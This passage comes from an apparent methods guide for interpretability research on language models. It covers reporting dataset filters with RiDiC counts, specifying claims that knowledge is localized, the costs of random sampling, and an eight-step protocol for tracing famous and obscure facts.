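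- *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a test on a model that does not exist yet, so nobody can have tried it first. The plan has to say which future models would qualify and when to discard one for producing too many invalid outputs.

### Reporting the filters and the measure

Readers need to know how many items each filter removed. RiDiC gives these counts for all three of its classes.

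| Items remaining | Rivers | Natural disasters | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata entries | 426,449 | 6,948 | 12,917 |
| With an English name | 330,789 | 5,890 | 11,300 |
| With an English Wikipedia page | 40,914 | 3,706 | 7,347 |
| With a page longer than a stub | 17,783 | 3,413 | 6,445 |

RiDiC applied the same filtering rules to each category, and they kept about half of the disasters and cars but only 4% of the rivers. RiDiC acknowledges that removing short pages tilted the dataset slightly towards popular entities. Counts like these also let readers calculate worst-case bounds, but the original causal tracing paper does not report such counts.

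Ideally, a study would report how many facts it lost for each popularity tier and kind of knowledge. Losing 40% of the facts evenly across tiers is much less worrying than losing most of the obscure facts and hardly any of the famous ones.

A claim that knowledge is localized also needs enough detail for someone else to test the same claim. The table lists what to state, with examples from an imaginary study.

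| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The knowledge and the prompts that test it | The cities of 500 buildings, with five wordings for each |
| The kind of localization | Causal |
| The units | The model's own MLP layers, rather than autoencoder features |
| The budget and how to count it | At most three of 32 layers |
| The procedure | Noise level, number of layers restored together, and threshold for success |
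| The comparison | The same test on random sets of three layers |

### Cost, unclear populations and unknown facts

A random sample can be small enough to be practical, even though random items take more work than convenient ones and produce more failures. In the reweighting example, 246 randomly chosen items were as informative as 1,000 lopsided ones. If an attribution graph takes an expert two hours, 30 random prompts would take 60 hours and would be enough to estimate a success rate of around 25% to within about 15 points. A large collection of chosen successes can't provide that estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many checks can reuse activity the researchers have already saved, and that 20 random controls are enough for a test at the 5% level. The extra work is a bigger problem for long procedures, where a person may have to judge every output.

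Nobody has a complete list of what a model knows, but researchers can sample from a list they do have, such as rivers with English Wikipedia pages, and limit their claim to it. When they disagree about the weights, they can report an average for each set of weights. If the averages are 60% and 70%, and the method is good enough at either, the disagreement has no practical consequence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that researchers could still define their target in a way that favours their preferred explanation, but argues that readers can at least see the choice. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

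Worst-case bounds count every missing item as a success for the upper bound and as a failure for the lower bound, which makes them much too wide if the missing items include facts the model never learned. The study should instead report the share of sampled facts that the model knows and the share of known facts that localize, calculating both under a strict rule for what counts as known and a generous one. Editing largely avoids the problem, since researchers can try to write a new fact about a subject whether or not the model knew the old one.

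### A protocol for tracing famous and obscure facts

Editing studies have not settled whether a fact's fame makes its causal location sharper. The plan below would test this in one open model, and researchers could adapt it to other questions.

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the model, the population and the measure, for example the share of known facts about entities with English Wikipedia pages that have concentrated tracing effects. Decide whether to weight by entity, by page views or both.
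2. Draw 60 relations at random, then five subjects from each of three popularity tiers within each relation, for 900 facts. Every relation then appears in every tier, so an easy relation cannot make one tier look better than another. With a $\rho$ of 0.27, these facts would be worth about 190 independent ones for the overall average, compared with 36 if the 900 facts came from only ten relations.
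3. Add a separate group of short procedures that a program can score, choose a suitable measure for them, and report their results separately.
4. Use 100 other facts to settle the noise level, the number of layers to restore together and the threshold for concentration. Leave these facts out of the results, and publish the plan and the full list of items before going further.
5. Test each fact with five wordings, and apply both a strict and a generous rule for whether the model knows it. Record how many facts each rule removes from each tier.
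6. Trace every known fact under all five wordings. If the noise barely lowers the probability of the right answer, mark the fact as unscoreable and keep it in the count.
7. Draw 50 of the facts that failed the strict rule at random, and try harder to find out whether the model knows them, with more wordings and worked examples in the prompt. Trace those it turns out to know.
8. Report the result for each tier, the reweighted averages, intervals from resampling whole relations, and worst-case bounds that allow for the unscoreable facts. Publish the result for every item, including the failures.
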